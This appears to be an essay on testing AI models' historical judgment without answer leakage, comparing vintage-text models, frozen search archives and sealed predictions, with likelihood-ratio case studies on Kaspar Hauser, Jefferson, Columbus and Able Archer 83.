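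In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that performance fell sharply from contaminated to decontaminated datasets, from Western to global history, and from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the decline came from removing contamination. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is beyond leading models, but the paper dates from November 2025 and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The results are still a good reason to distrust high scores on history questions whose answers have long been online.

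### What the checks miss

The most common check compares accuracy before and after the cutoff, as Siu and colleagues did. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can wrongly suggest that a model already knew the answers. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have learned the answers. Four of them still did better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061. The earlier questions were easier because a model knows more about the world as it is just after the cutoff than as it is a year later.

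The check can also miss a leak. If the questions from before the cutoff were harder, memory could raise the scores on them to match the scores on later questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't show how much of a score comes from leakage, however many questions there are. Siu and colleagues partly guarded against this by comparing the models with the count of past trials on the same cases, which would have shown if the later cases were easier.

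A sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff is better evidence that a model already knew the answers, since performance based only on background knowledge should decline gradually. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop in GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, using 60 questions from the three months before it and 339 from the three months after. Historical disputes are resolved far too rarely to provide that many questions.

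An examiner can instead question the model about the deciding fact, preferably after recording its judgment so that the questions don't hint at the answer. Asking the model whether it knows the fact is unreliable. GPT-5 correctly answered questions about 76% of Qian and colleagues' harder facts but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. When it said it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing.

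Making the model choose among several answers is better, and asking for details that nobody could have worked out, such as which of Osric's teeth yielded the genome, is best. One correct guess about a tooth would prove little, but a run of correct guesses about such details would be hard to explain without a leak. Sarkar and Vafa used this idea when they asked Llama 2 to pick the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives. They told it to use only information from before election day, yet it was right 70% to 80% of the time.

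A model that fails the probe may still have learned the conclusion without the details. A statistical test in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) can show that memorized material affects a model's forecasts, but not how much.

Rewording the question catches a model that memorized the test's exact text, but not one that learned the answer only from a news report. Zhang and Stadie tried a subtler version that averages a model's forecasts over many rewordings and looks for forecasts that lean toward the correct answer but not far enough, a pattern partial memorization would cause. The method misses complete memorization, because a perfect forecast has no error to examine, and overconfidence can also hide the pattern. After adjustment, it detected leaks the researchers had planted, but it failed their own reliability check on leading models.

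### Which disputes are still usable?

The classic disputes over Katyn, the Korean War and Richard III cannot be used to test an ordinary current model's judgment. The answers have been in print for years, so a model that gets them right may simply be remembering them, and neither instructions nor disguised names can rule that out.

The 2015 results on steppe ancestry cannot be used either. The Danish question could test only models released before its 2024 preprint. The malaria DNA question could test only models released before June 2026, and the AMTRUNK question only those released before 17 November 2026.

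For ordinary models, the safe disputes are those whose deciding evidence first became public after the model's release. Few disputes will qualify for any one model. Paleka and colleagues found that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates and that new models were arriving faster, which leaves less time to test each model before its successor is trained on the answers. Using older cases would require a vintage model, trained only on text from before the discovery, and a frozen evidence set instead of live search.

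## How can a model be kept from knowing the answer?

An examiner can keep an answer from a model in three ways: train the model only on older text, restrict what a current model can look up, or ask the question before anyone has the answer. Training on old text makes the most cases usable, but so far it has produced only weak models. Restricting searches works with any model but doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Asking early prevents almost every leak and works with the strongest models, but the examiner has to wait for the evidence that settles the question.

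### Training only on old text

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden hopes that someone will train a capable model that has seen nothing from the last 3 years, or 30, or possibly 300. Researchers could use it as a "lab" by having it forecast far ahead with different ways of reasoning and checking which ones did best. The same model could judge historical disputes. If its training text stopped in 2011, it couldn't have read about Richard III's skeleton, which was found in 2012.

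Finnveden suggests training a model on all its text in date order. A developer who saved a copy at each stage would get a series of models with different cutoffs from one run. But the developer would have to commit to this before starting an expensive run, and would first need smaller trials to show that the order does no harm. Developers may also want to spread repeated readings of a text across the whole run, but here the model has to finish each year's text before starting the next. For a cutoff more than a century ago, there is so little text that modern models would have to write most of the training text, and they could pass on hints of what happened later.

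Finnveden also argues that some dating errors do little harm. Mistaking an old text for a new one loses only a little data. Mistaking a new text for an old one may not matter much either if the text is hard to recognize as new, because it probably reveals little about the present. That last argument is weaker for historical disputes than for forecasts, because a modern editor's footnote can look just like the chronicle around it and still give a king's cause of death.

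### Three vintage models and their leaks

The largest of the three is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, which US copyright no longer restricts, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases.

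Later knowledge can get into such a collection through misdated documents or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. The team removed suspect documents with a classifier that detects anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, produced text naming Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listing New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

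Conventional software for turning scanned pages into text makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but the team found that it sometimes inserts modern facts.

Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used modern Claude models to rate its answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in lists, like a modern chatbot. The leak affected only style, but it shows that modern models can influence a vintage one even after its makers have filtered the old text.

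Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained their 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English dated 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from Harvard Library's books. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they accepted only answers made from words in an old source passage, plus common words such as "the".

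They then tested several vintage models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. One test measures how surprising a model finds a description of an event. If the model gives the description a probability P, and the description is n bytes long, the surprise per byte is

−log₂(P) / n.

An event should be more surprising to a model whose training data doesn't mention it. The vintage models' surprise rose for events around their training cutoffs and stayed higher for later ones, while a modern model's stayed roughly flat. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise when they measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times feature.

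The other test asks a model what an event was and when it happened, using the 1,744 events that a modern model could identify:

| Model | Correct details and year, before cutoff | Correct details and year, after cutoff | Correct details only, before cutoff | Correct details only, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (conversational version) | 34.5% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (version with the most instruction training) | 6.2% | 0.1% | 20.3% | 0.6% |

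The leaks may be larger than they look. TypewriterLM fully identified only 6.2% of the events it should have been able to identify, so its training data may also have covered many later events that it couldn't describe. The result for talkie is more reassuring because its recall is better. But the test evidently misses some leaks, since talkie got no later event fully right even though its developers had already found that it contained information about the postwar world.

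Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that had started before 1913 and continued for decades. The library's records gave the year each series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

Chinese books were a harder problem because the open collections don't give their dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted a model whose knowledge stopped at 1840, and first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Most of the resulting collection dated from 1644 or earlier, but twentieth-century material was scattered through it. When Liu gave the model the names of the Qing emperors' reigns through the one current in 1840, it added the next reign, which began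 in 1851.

For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model classify 9,643 books from their titles, categories, lengths and opening characters. Liu kept the large religious collections without dating each book, then deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, publishers or modern scholars. The final model has 983 million parameters and was trained on 12,262 books.

Liu also searched the cleaned text for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules hadn't used, because searching for the same giveaway words could only confirm that the deletion had worked. Liu found at least four whole books that appear to be from after 1840, notes from 1914 and 1921, and a medical classic with 2,741 comments by its 1924 editor.

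Liu tested the model on histories compiled after 1840 and divided its surprise by a modern model's, because some passages are harder than others. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But it had already started rising by the 1820s, because most of the court chronicles in the training text end in 1820. In a smaller version of the model, the increase was 33%, and adding later court records to the training text cut it to 16%. The measure therefore shows how much of a period's record is in the training text, but it doesn't show that the text contains nothing later. None of Liu's tests of the finished model detected the later material that the search of the books had found.

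This is a serious limitation for an examiner, because a single editor's note can contain the answer to a historical question, and an average over thousands of events won't reveal that note. It is better to search the training text for the deciding fact. An examiner can do this with an openly released collection such as TypewriterLM's but not with the private training data of a commercial model.

### Too weak to be superhuman

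On an easy set of school science questions, talkie scored 55.8% and TypewriterLM scored 43.3%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 77.4%. On a harder set, where guessing would give about 25%, talkie scored 35.6% and Qwen3-4B scored 51.6%.

Some of the difference comes from modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of everyday reasoning questions in old-fashioned prose, Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie went from 51.2% to 52.3%. Vintage models can also be better at recognizing what people of the time would have written. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. When models were scored by the probabilities they gave to possible answers, talkie slightly outperformed a modern model with 72 billion parameters. But vintage models could not compete with commercial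 models at writing their own answers, and a historian's judgment is much closer to writing an answer than to recognizing one.

A vintage model's mistakes about a disputed death are therefore weak evidence of what current AI can do. These models also can't show superhuman judgment if they struggle with school science. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much better than talkie but still far behind the models of late 2026.

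The cutoff also has to fall between the dispute and the discovery. TypewriterLM's cutoff is two years before Hrozný announced that Hittite was Indo-European, so an examiner could ask it whether the parent language had consonants that had been lost in every language then known to belong to the family. But its training text is in English, and much of that debate was in French and German. The Cold War disputes would require a model whose training text stops in the 1980s, and most text from then is still in copyright. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, built mainly for finance research, that have yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024 and up to 4 billion parameters. An examiner could ask a version with a 2014 cutoff the question about steppe ancestry in central Germany.

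For now, vintage models are most useful for the kind of experiments Finnveden had in mind. An examiner could test whether a model judges old disputes better after arguing both sides, or after estimating how often similar rumors proved true. The examiner would need a separate test to find out whether a method that helps a weak model also helps a strong one.

### Freezing what a modern model can read

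To use a frozen evidence set with a current model, an examiner needs search software that hides everything dated after the question. Forecasting researchers have built several such systems.

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used 18.3 million posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit, dated January 2024 to January 2026. Reddit users can edit or delete their posts, so the researchers used monthly copies that no longer change. Their software checks each item's exact creation time against the question's cutoff before showing it to the model. They tested nine models on 216 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Each question came with the market price at the cutoff, which the researchers used as a human forecast to compare with the model's.

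Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models by as much as 23%. But it hurt forecasts most on entertainment questions, such as whether a song would reach number one. The models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence and dropped the sensible assumption that a song probably won't reach number one. A historical archive full of repeated rumors could mislead a model similarly.

The choice of questions may have made the archive look more useful than it was. The researchers used a language model to find evidence in the archive for and against the actual outcome, and kept only questions with strong evidence. In a historical test, the equivalent mistake would be to include the ambassador's letter about fever because King Osric turned out to have had one. To avoid this, someone who doesn't know the answer should choose the sources.

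FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a much larger set of 1,907 resolved questions. Each comes with tens of thousands of web pages that the company saved before the question resolved, so the pages contain no later edits. Whatever the model requests, the server returns only pages from on or before the simulated date. Each forecast costs about $1 with a leading model, and the company can grade the whole set within hours. It reports that systems rank in much the same order as they do on live questions. But a team that keeps adjusting its system to one set of questions can fit that set too closely, so the company still uses live tournaments as its final check. With a small collection of historical disputes, this would happen even sooner.

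Hiding later articles doesn't remove what a model learned in training. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 345 questions and 14,141 dated articles, which hides any article from after the simulated date. The paper also tested models without search on 120 of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 69.2% right, but only 52.7% on the 55 questions that remained after removing those that had opened before its training cutoff. Memory may explain the drop, though the remaining questions may also have been harder. Hiding later articles couldn't have prevented any memory effect here, because the model wasn't searching.

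On questions each model was unlikely to remember, searching the frozen articles raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. Moving the simulated date to the day before the outcome raised it to 74.7%. Accuracy was 88.8% with the live web, where later reports could reveal the result.

Ye and colleagues describe frozen search and retraining as complementary, since frozen search controls what a model can look up and retraining controls what it can remember. Testing a strong current model therefore still requires disputes settled after its release, even when its sources are frozen.

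A set of historical sources can be simpler than a copy of the web. For Osric, the examiner could supply scans of the chronicle, the letter and the physician's notes, plus everything historians had published about his death by the end of 2024. The examiner would use editions printed by then and remove later catalog entries. The examiner could also give historians the same material, and their answers would provide a fair expert baseline.

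### Sealing predictions before the answer exists

The cleanest approach is to record a model's answer before anyone sequences the tooth or opens the file. The examiner doesn't know the answer either, so the wording of the question can't give it away. A test could work like this:

1. **Choose the questions.** Suitable subjects include bones that no laboratory has dated, teeth that nobody has sequenced, unread scrolls and closed government files. Publish the full list of subjects so that nobody can later drop the awkward ones.
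2. **Write the criteria.** State which finding would support each answer, and what happens if the sample contains no DNA or the file stays closed.
3. **Record the answers.** Give models and specialists the same evidence and have each state probabilities without seeing the others'. Exclude anyone who has read the file or seen early laboratory results.
4. **Seal them.** Put the questions, criteria, evidence, exact model versions and answers in one computer file. Add a long random string, then publish the file's cryptographic hash somewhere that records the date.
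5. **Wait, then open them.** Have someone who hasn't seen the predictions apply the criteria to the new evidence. Then publish the file.

A cryptographic hash is like a fingerprint for a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash is published first and the file years later, anyone can calculate the file's hash and check that the two match.

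The random string keeps readers from guessing the sealed prediction. If the file contained only "fever, 70%", a reader could calculate the hashes of "fever, 1%", "fever, 2%" and so on until one matched. A hash also doesn't show how many predictions someone made, so a dishonest examiner could seal one file predicting fever and another predicting poison, then reveal only the successful one. Publishing one hash for the whole test, along with the list of subjects, makes this much harder.

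If the examiner published the predictions instead, they might influence the historians who later interpret the file. They could also end up in the training data of the next model in the test.

### The FBI's recordings of Martin Luther King

In 1977 a US court ordered the FBI to give the National Archives its records of its surveillance of Martin Luther King, including tapes and documents. The order sealed them for 50 years, until 31 January 2027, according to a report carried by News-Press NOW.

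In January 2025 President Trump ordered the release of records about King's assassination, and the government asked the court to lift the seal early. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the civil rights group King had led, objected in its *Plaintiffs' Response in Opposition to the United States' Motion to Unseal Tapes* (2025). UATL's *Battle over unsealing King files ignites fears of tarnishing legacy* (2025) reports that in June the judge, Richard Leon, said "This is delicate stuff" and was willing to look through an inventory for material about the assassination.

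He refused the request on 18 November 2025 (New Journal and Guide, *SCLC Victory*). According to Amsterdam News (2025), he ruled that public curiosity did not outweigh the King family's privacy. The original seal therefore still stood in early December 2026, with about eight weeks left.

The government released a large set of other King records in July 2025, which PBS's *Trump administration releases FBI records on MLK Jr. despite his family's opposition* (2025) describes as having been under the 1977 seal. The release can't have included everything the court had sealed, because the judge was still deciding four months later whether to open the surveillance files. An examiner would have to compare the July release with the inventory before treating any question as unanswered.

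The public may not hear the tapes in February 2027. The National Archives doesn't appear to have announced what it will open or when. Archivists may need to review the material for private information about King and the people recorded with him, and someone could ask the court to extend the seal. A sealed prediction should therefore have a deadline, and the question should be void if the relevant tape is still closed by then.

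The tapes would be most useful for checking the FBI's paperwork. Agents' summaries of some surveillance are already public, but historians have reason to distrust them because the bureau was trying to discredit King. An examiner could take a summary and ask the model whether the recording contains the words it attributes to King. The test could use conversations about politics and leave out private life, which the court wanted to protect. Some contamination would still be possible, because FBI staff heard the recordings and may have described them in documents or memoirs.

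The closed records of a US House committee are more relevant to the dispute over who killed King than the tapes, which may not reveal anything about it. In 1979 the committee concluded that James Earl Ray had shot King and that there was a "likelihood of conspiracy", probably involving reward money from white nationalists in St. Louis. King's family maintains that someone else fired the shot. The Indypendent's *Calls Grow for Releasing Sealed Congressional Records That Could Shed More Light* (2026) reports that nearly all the committee's investigative records on King were still sealed in November 2026.

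The committee relied heavily on an informant it called "witness A". A good sealed question would be whether the committee's files include an independent report of the offer of money from a second witness. The files could settle that, but they might still not show whether there was a conspiracy.

### Waiting for the result

A prediction about a government file may take so long to grade that nobody still uses the model that made it. Predictions about laboratory samples can be graded much sooner. If the team that studied Viking Age Denmark had first given models and archaeologists a description of each grave and asked about the person's ancestry, it could have graded hundreds of answers when the sequencing finished, and the results would not have been in any model's training data. Many of the results would have been related, since people in the same cemetery often share ancestors, and few of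 the graves were the subject of a famous dispute.

| Design | Contamination risk | Waiting time | Strength of model | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage model | Moderate. Misdated texts and modern notes get in, though an examiner can search an open training collection for the answer. | None for disputes already settled | Weak. The largest model described here has 13 billion parameters. | Potentially many, from disputes settled after the cutoff |
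| Frozen evidence set with a current model | Low for search, but high for memory unless the evidence appeared after the model's release | None once the evidence is public | As strong as any model released before the evidence appeared | Thousands for forecasting, but few for historical disputes |
| Sealed predictions | Lowest, especially for samples nobody has analyzed. People may already have described the contents of a closed file. | Often months for laboratory samples, and years or decades for files | The strongest available when the examiner seals the answers | Possibly hundreds from one large laboratory project, but few from famous closed files |

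## When does new evidence count as a reliable answer?

A new document or genome can mislead the person grading a model's sealed prediction. For example, a tooth sampled for DNA may come from the wrong grave, or the laboratory may have sequenced DNA from a museum curator who handled it. New evidence rarely settles a dispute outright, so the grader needs to know how much it changes the odds before marking the model right or wrong.

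### How far evidence moves the odds

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one answer is true, divided by its probability if the rival answer is true. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if A) / P(evidence if B)

Suppose some people think a dead man was a lost prince, and a laboratory compares blood from his shirt with blood from the prince's family. If he was not the prince, an authentic sample will show a mismatch with probability 0.99. If he was, an error will still produce one with probability 0.01. A mismatch is therefore 99 times as likely if he was not the prince, so it turns even odds into a 99% probability that he was not.

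Suppose there is a 10% chance that the blood is someone else's. In that case, a mismatch has probability 0.99 whoever the man was. If he was not the prince, the overall probability of a mismatch is still 0.99. If he was, it is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108. The ratio drops from 99 to about 9, and confidence falls from 99% to about 90%. Even a laboratory that never made a mistake with authentic blood would raise the ratio only to 10, because the doubt about the shirt would remain.

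The probability of a match also depends on the starting odds. *The Unique Identification of an Unknown Soldier from the Estonian War* compares DNA from a soldier's tooth with DNA from two men who might belong to his male line. One man matched, with a likelihood ratio of about 4 million. The other differed slightly at three markers, and his ratio was about 7, which the paper calls very weak evidence. From even odds, a ratio of 7 gives an 88% probability that he belongs to the soldier's male line. If he were one of a hundred equally plausible candidates, that probability would be less than 7%, while a ratio of 4 million would still give more than 99.99%.

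### Kaspar Hauser's blood and hair

In May 1828 a boy of about sixteen appeared in Nuremberg, hardly able to speak. He carried a letter whose anonymous writer claimed to have kept him in isolation since 1812. The boy called himself Kaspar Hauser, and he died of a stab wound in 1833. Many people believed he was a prince of Baden whom kidnappers had swapped for a dying baby so that another branch of the family could inherit. Others thought he was a fraud.

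If Hauser was the prince, his mitochondrial DNA should match that of his supposed mother's maternal relatives. In 1996 laboratories in Munich and Birmingham tested a bloodstain on underwear that Hauser had supposedly worn when he was stabbed, and found seven differences. Times Higher Education reported that Hauser was an impostor and quoted Der Spiegel, which had commissioned the work: "The fairytale prince's mystique has been shattered." But there were rumors that people had touched up the bloodstain for museum display, the kind of doubt that reduced 99% to 90% in the example.

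In 2001 and 2002 a laboratory in Münster tested Hauser's hair and swabs from his clothing. The sequence from the hair differed from the Baden family's at only one position. Under the rules of the time, that was too little to exclude a relationship, so he might have been the prince after all.

*Kaspar Hauser's alleged noble origin* (Parson, Amory and colleagues, 2024) explains what probably went wrong. The older sequencing method needed longer pieces of DNA than had survived in the hairs, so it seems to have read someone else's DNA. The sequence it found is the most common one in western Eurasia, shared by about 15% of people there. ISHI News' *The Kaspar Hauser Enigma* describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Researchers damaged one kind of mitochondrial DNA with ultraviolet light, then mixed it with an intact kind. The older method largely missed the damaged DNA, so the intact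 DNA appeared to be the only kind present, while the newer method detected both.

A laboratory in Innsbruck used newer methods to test twelve single hairs from three sources. Ten gave readable results, which agreed with one another and with the bloodstain tested in 1996. A laboratory in Potsdam then tested another of Hauser's hairs and an unrelated one without knowing whose they were. Hauser's hair gave the same sequence.

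At most about one person in 410 shares that sequence. If all three investigations had gone wrong separately, the chance that two of them would match the third is 1/410 × 1/410, or 1 in 168,100. Parson and colleagues convert this into a 99.9994% probability that Hauser was not the prince. But 1 in 168,100 is the probability of matching results if all three were errors, not the probability that they were errors. The calculation also assumes that no single mistake affected all three. That seems reasonable, because the two locks of hair have separate, traceable histories and different scientists did the work. If such agreement reduced the chance of a wrong sample in the invented example from 10% to 0.1%, confidence would return to 98.9%.

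An examiner who resolved the question in 1996 would have been right, but one who reviewed it in 2002 might have reopened it for a bad reason. Only the question about the prince is settled. Parson and colleagues warn that their result isn't evidence that Hauser was a liar, and say he may have been the victim of a crime whoever his parents were.

### When DNA fits several people

Even a sound test on the right sample can leave more than one possible answer. Thomas Jefferson, the third US president, may have fathered the children of Sally Hemings, a woman he enslaved. In 1998 Eugene Foster and colleagues compared Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son. Jefferson had no acknowledged sons, so they used descendants of his uncle. Jobling (2011), one of the researchers, recalls in *Father figures* that a descendant of Hemings's last child, Eston, carried the same rare type. He acknowledges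 that Jefferson's brother Randolph would have had the same Y chromosome.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone had thought before the test that there was a 40% chance that Thomas was Eston's father, a 10% chance that Randolph was, and a 50% chance that it was a man from outside the family. The match almost rules out an outsider, so the probability rises to about 80% for Thomas and 20% for Randolph. Thomas is still four times as likely as Randolph, just as he was before the test. Telling the brothers apart requires other evidence, such as the records that place Thomas at Monticello, his estate, nine months before the birth of each of Hemings's children.

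The paper's title, *Jefferson fathered slave's last child*, stated more than a Y chromosome can establish. Jobling also regrets how quickly the journal published it, during the scandal over President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky. The Woodson family, who had long believed they descended from Jefferson through Hemings's first son, learned from a magazine's phone call that their Y chromosomes didn't match his.

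Mismatches can be just as easy to overrate. The skeleton of Richard III failed a Y-chromosome comparison with men who should have belonged to his male line, as *Forensic use of Y-chromosome DNA* notes. *Identification of the remains of King Richard III* (2014) reports that these five men were 24 to 26 generations distant from him, and that one did not belong to the same male line as the other four. In the Jefferson study, about 1.5% of the recorded fathers were not the biological ones. At that rate, the chance of at least one break in 25 generations is about 31%. A stranger's skeleton would almost certainly have shown a mismatch, so the likelihood ratio against Richard is only about 3, and the evidence in his favor was far stronger.

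### Columbus on television

In October 2024 a Spanish television documentary announced that Christopher Columbus was Jewish and came from Spain, not from Genoa as most historians believe. The forensic scientist José Antonio Lorente and his team at the University of Granada made the claim without publishing any data. In DW's *Columbus stays Italian until Spanish scientists publish data* (2024), the geneticist Iain Mathieson objected that DNA can at most show that someone probably had Jewish relatives. Another geneticist, Toomas Kivisild, said that Y-chromosome and mitochondrial DNA could not conclusively distinguish Spanish from Italian or Sephardic Jewish ancestry. The likelihood ratio between these answers may therefore be close to 1. An older press report on Canal UGR, the university's news site, said that Lorente could hardly tell Catalan men named Colom from Genoese men named Colombo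 with standard tests.

WBHM's *Christopher Columbus may have been a Spanish Jew* explains how the documentary used Columbus's Jewish ancestry to argue that he came from Spain. The documentary gave an estimate of only 10,000 to 15,000 Jews on the Italian peninsula in his time, far fewer than in Spain. That is a sensible way to set the starting odds that a Jewish Columbus was Spanish, but it isn't a finding about his bones. An examiner who used it to settle the question would be grading models on whether they agreed with a population estimate.

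Lorente promised to present full results that November. Cassen (2025), in *Beyond Columbus*, repeated Spanish DNA experts' complaint that Lorente had spent twenty years on Columbus without putting any results through peer review. A year later, Maturana (2026), in *Galician genes*, listed the still-missing data among the objections to Lorente's claim.

By then a team had reached a rival result after testing twelve skeletons from a crypt near Seville where descendants of Columbus are buried. Two of them shared DNA although the records showed no relationship. One was Columbus's great-great-grandson, and the other was a countess from a Galician family who had married into his. The team searched 16 generations of family trees for a common ancestor and settled on Pedro Álvarez de Sotomayor, a Galician nobleman who disappears from the records around 1486. When they removed him from the tree, the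 link between the two skeletons vanished. The 2024 documentary had excluded a Galician origin, according to VigoÉ.

The team's preprint, *Archaeogenomic and Bioinformatic Analysis of the Columbus Lineage*, describes its evidence as "indirect but consistent", and "indirect" deserves more weight than "consistent". The argument starts from a family link that the records don't show. The records may lack other links too, and removing people from the family tree can't test the role of an ancestor who was never in it. Any test should treat Columbus's origin as unresolved until someone publishes the raw data and an independent laboratory repeats the analysis.

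### What can go wrong with documents

A document doesn't degrade into ambiguous fragments as DNA does, but it can mislead in ways that bones cannot, most simply by being forged. In April 1983 the German magazine Stern announced that it had Hitler's diaries. Handwriting experts had vouched for them, but some of the writing they used for comparison came from the same forger, Konrad Kujau. Within two weeks, West Germany's Federal Archives had found postwar materials in the volumes. The handwriting match had a likelihood ratio near 1, because Kujau's diaries would naturally resemble his other forgeries.

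Someone who wrote an authentic document may still have had a reason to lie. In his will of 1498, Columbus stated that he was born in Genoa. This is evidence for Genoa, because a Genoese was much more likely to write that than a Galician with a secret. Supporters of the Galician theory reply that a man who had hidden his past for decades would not reveal it at the end. They are in effect giving the will a likelihood ratio of 1, which is too low, but a possible motive to lie does make the will weaker evidence.

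When a government releases only some of its files, failing to find a document in them is weaker evidence that it never existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification and the "Crisis" in Intelligence History* describes how the US government planned to work through a backlog of more than 400 million pages. Reviewers would withhold a whole document if a single word in it was still classified. Two audits would check whether reviewers had cleared anything secret, but none would check whether they had withheld too much. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50% chance that a president issued a certain order, then fails to find it in the released files. The probability that the president never issued it rises to 95% if such an order had a 95% chance of being released, but only to 59% if it had a 30% chance.

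Finally, an honest and complete document may still be wrong about what happened. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, gives two famous Cold War stories that are probably false: that US secretary of state John Foster Dulles refused to shake Chinese premier Zhou Enlai's hand, and that Nikita Khrushchev banged his shoe on a table at the United Nations. Many books repeat both stories, so a resolver who relied on the number of books would probably get them wrong.

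### Able Archer 83

All but the first of these problems affect the dispute Torigian was reviewing. In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, which simulated the change from conventional to nuclear war. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought it might be cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) presented a top secret report, which its editors had spent 12 years trying to obtain, as confirming that the scare was real. In the report, a board that advised the US president on intelligence concluded that relations with Moscow had been on a "hair trigger". Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, reached the opposite view, finding that Project RYaN, the Soviet effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack, was "nowhere near operational" at the time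 and that Moscow's allies had observed the exercise calmly. In February 2021 the State Department released more documents, and Kaplan (2021) took them to show that the superpowers had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known. Less than a month later, Miles (2021) again rejected the war scare in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*.

More files haven't settled the disagreement because few of them bear directly on the question. American reports record what American officials believed about Soviet fears, and records of calm observers don't show what a few Politburo leaders were thinking. Either kind of record could easily exist whichever side is right, so neither changes the odds much. What a file contains also depends on who was meant to read it. When the CIA prepared a version of one estimate for NATO allies, it cut every reference to Able Archer and to the danger of the Soviet reaction.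 A historian who had only that version might have concluded that the CIA wasn't worried.

The releases did settle smaller points. A letter in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) used a US Air Force report to correct another historian's dates for the exercise. An examiner could ask about those dates, or about what the advisory board concluded, but not yet about what Soviet leaders feared.

### How often resolution fails

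Forecasting sites provide the best figures on how often questions have to be annulled, because they write their criteria in advance and have resolved thousands of questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. Bosse and colleagues built software that drafted 14,073 questions and kept the best 1,499. When an expert checked 100 of those by hand, three had to be annulled. In two cases the permitted sources didn't publish the necessary data, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped data collection.

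The software also resolved the questions. Three runs of Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of late 2025, failed to agree on 131 of the 1,499. In the sample of 100, the system answered two questions wrongly and failed to annul two others. A newer model might do better, but these questions were easy to resolve. They were about events within the next three months, and a person needed only 13 minutes on average to check one. Nobody could check the Hauser question that quickly, and the failure rate for historical disputes is probably well above 8%.

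FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* also mentions recurring disputes over how the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi resolve their questions, and describes questions about obscure bureaucratic events as especially troublesome. It is hard to prove that such an event did not happen, since the lack of a report is only weak evidence, and historians have the same problem when they find no record of an order.

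### A graded standard

An examiner can grade both the model's answers and the reliability of the evidence used to check them. Each of the four levels of evidence here includes the requirements of the levels below it.

An answer is **specified** if the examiner wrote the criteria before the evidence appeared and published data meet them. Writing the criteria in advance takes almost no effort and stops anyone from deciding afterwards which reading of a result counts. The examiner should also state in the criteria when the question becomes void and what kind of publication is enough. A publication requirement would have excluded the Columbus documentary.

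Reliable evidence is authenticated, meaning that independent grounds connect the sample or document to the right person or office. Without those grounds, doubt about the source limits the likelihood ratio, however good the laboratory is.

A reliable answer has been **replicated**, meaning that a second team got the same answer from a different sample, or a second archive has a record that doesn't derive from the first. The repetition has to be able to expose the original mistake. Running Münster's method again on the same hairs might well have given the same misleading sequence. *Improved DNA Extraction and Illumina Sequencing of DNA* describes a better example. Remains attributed to Tsar Nicholas II had a mixture of two letters at one position in the mitochondrial DNA where his living relatives had only one, and skeptics called this a mismatch. Researchers then tested his brother's remains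 and found the same mixture.

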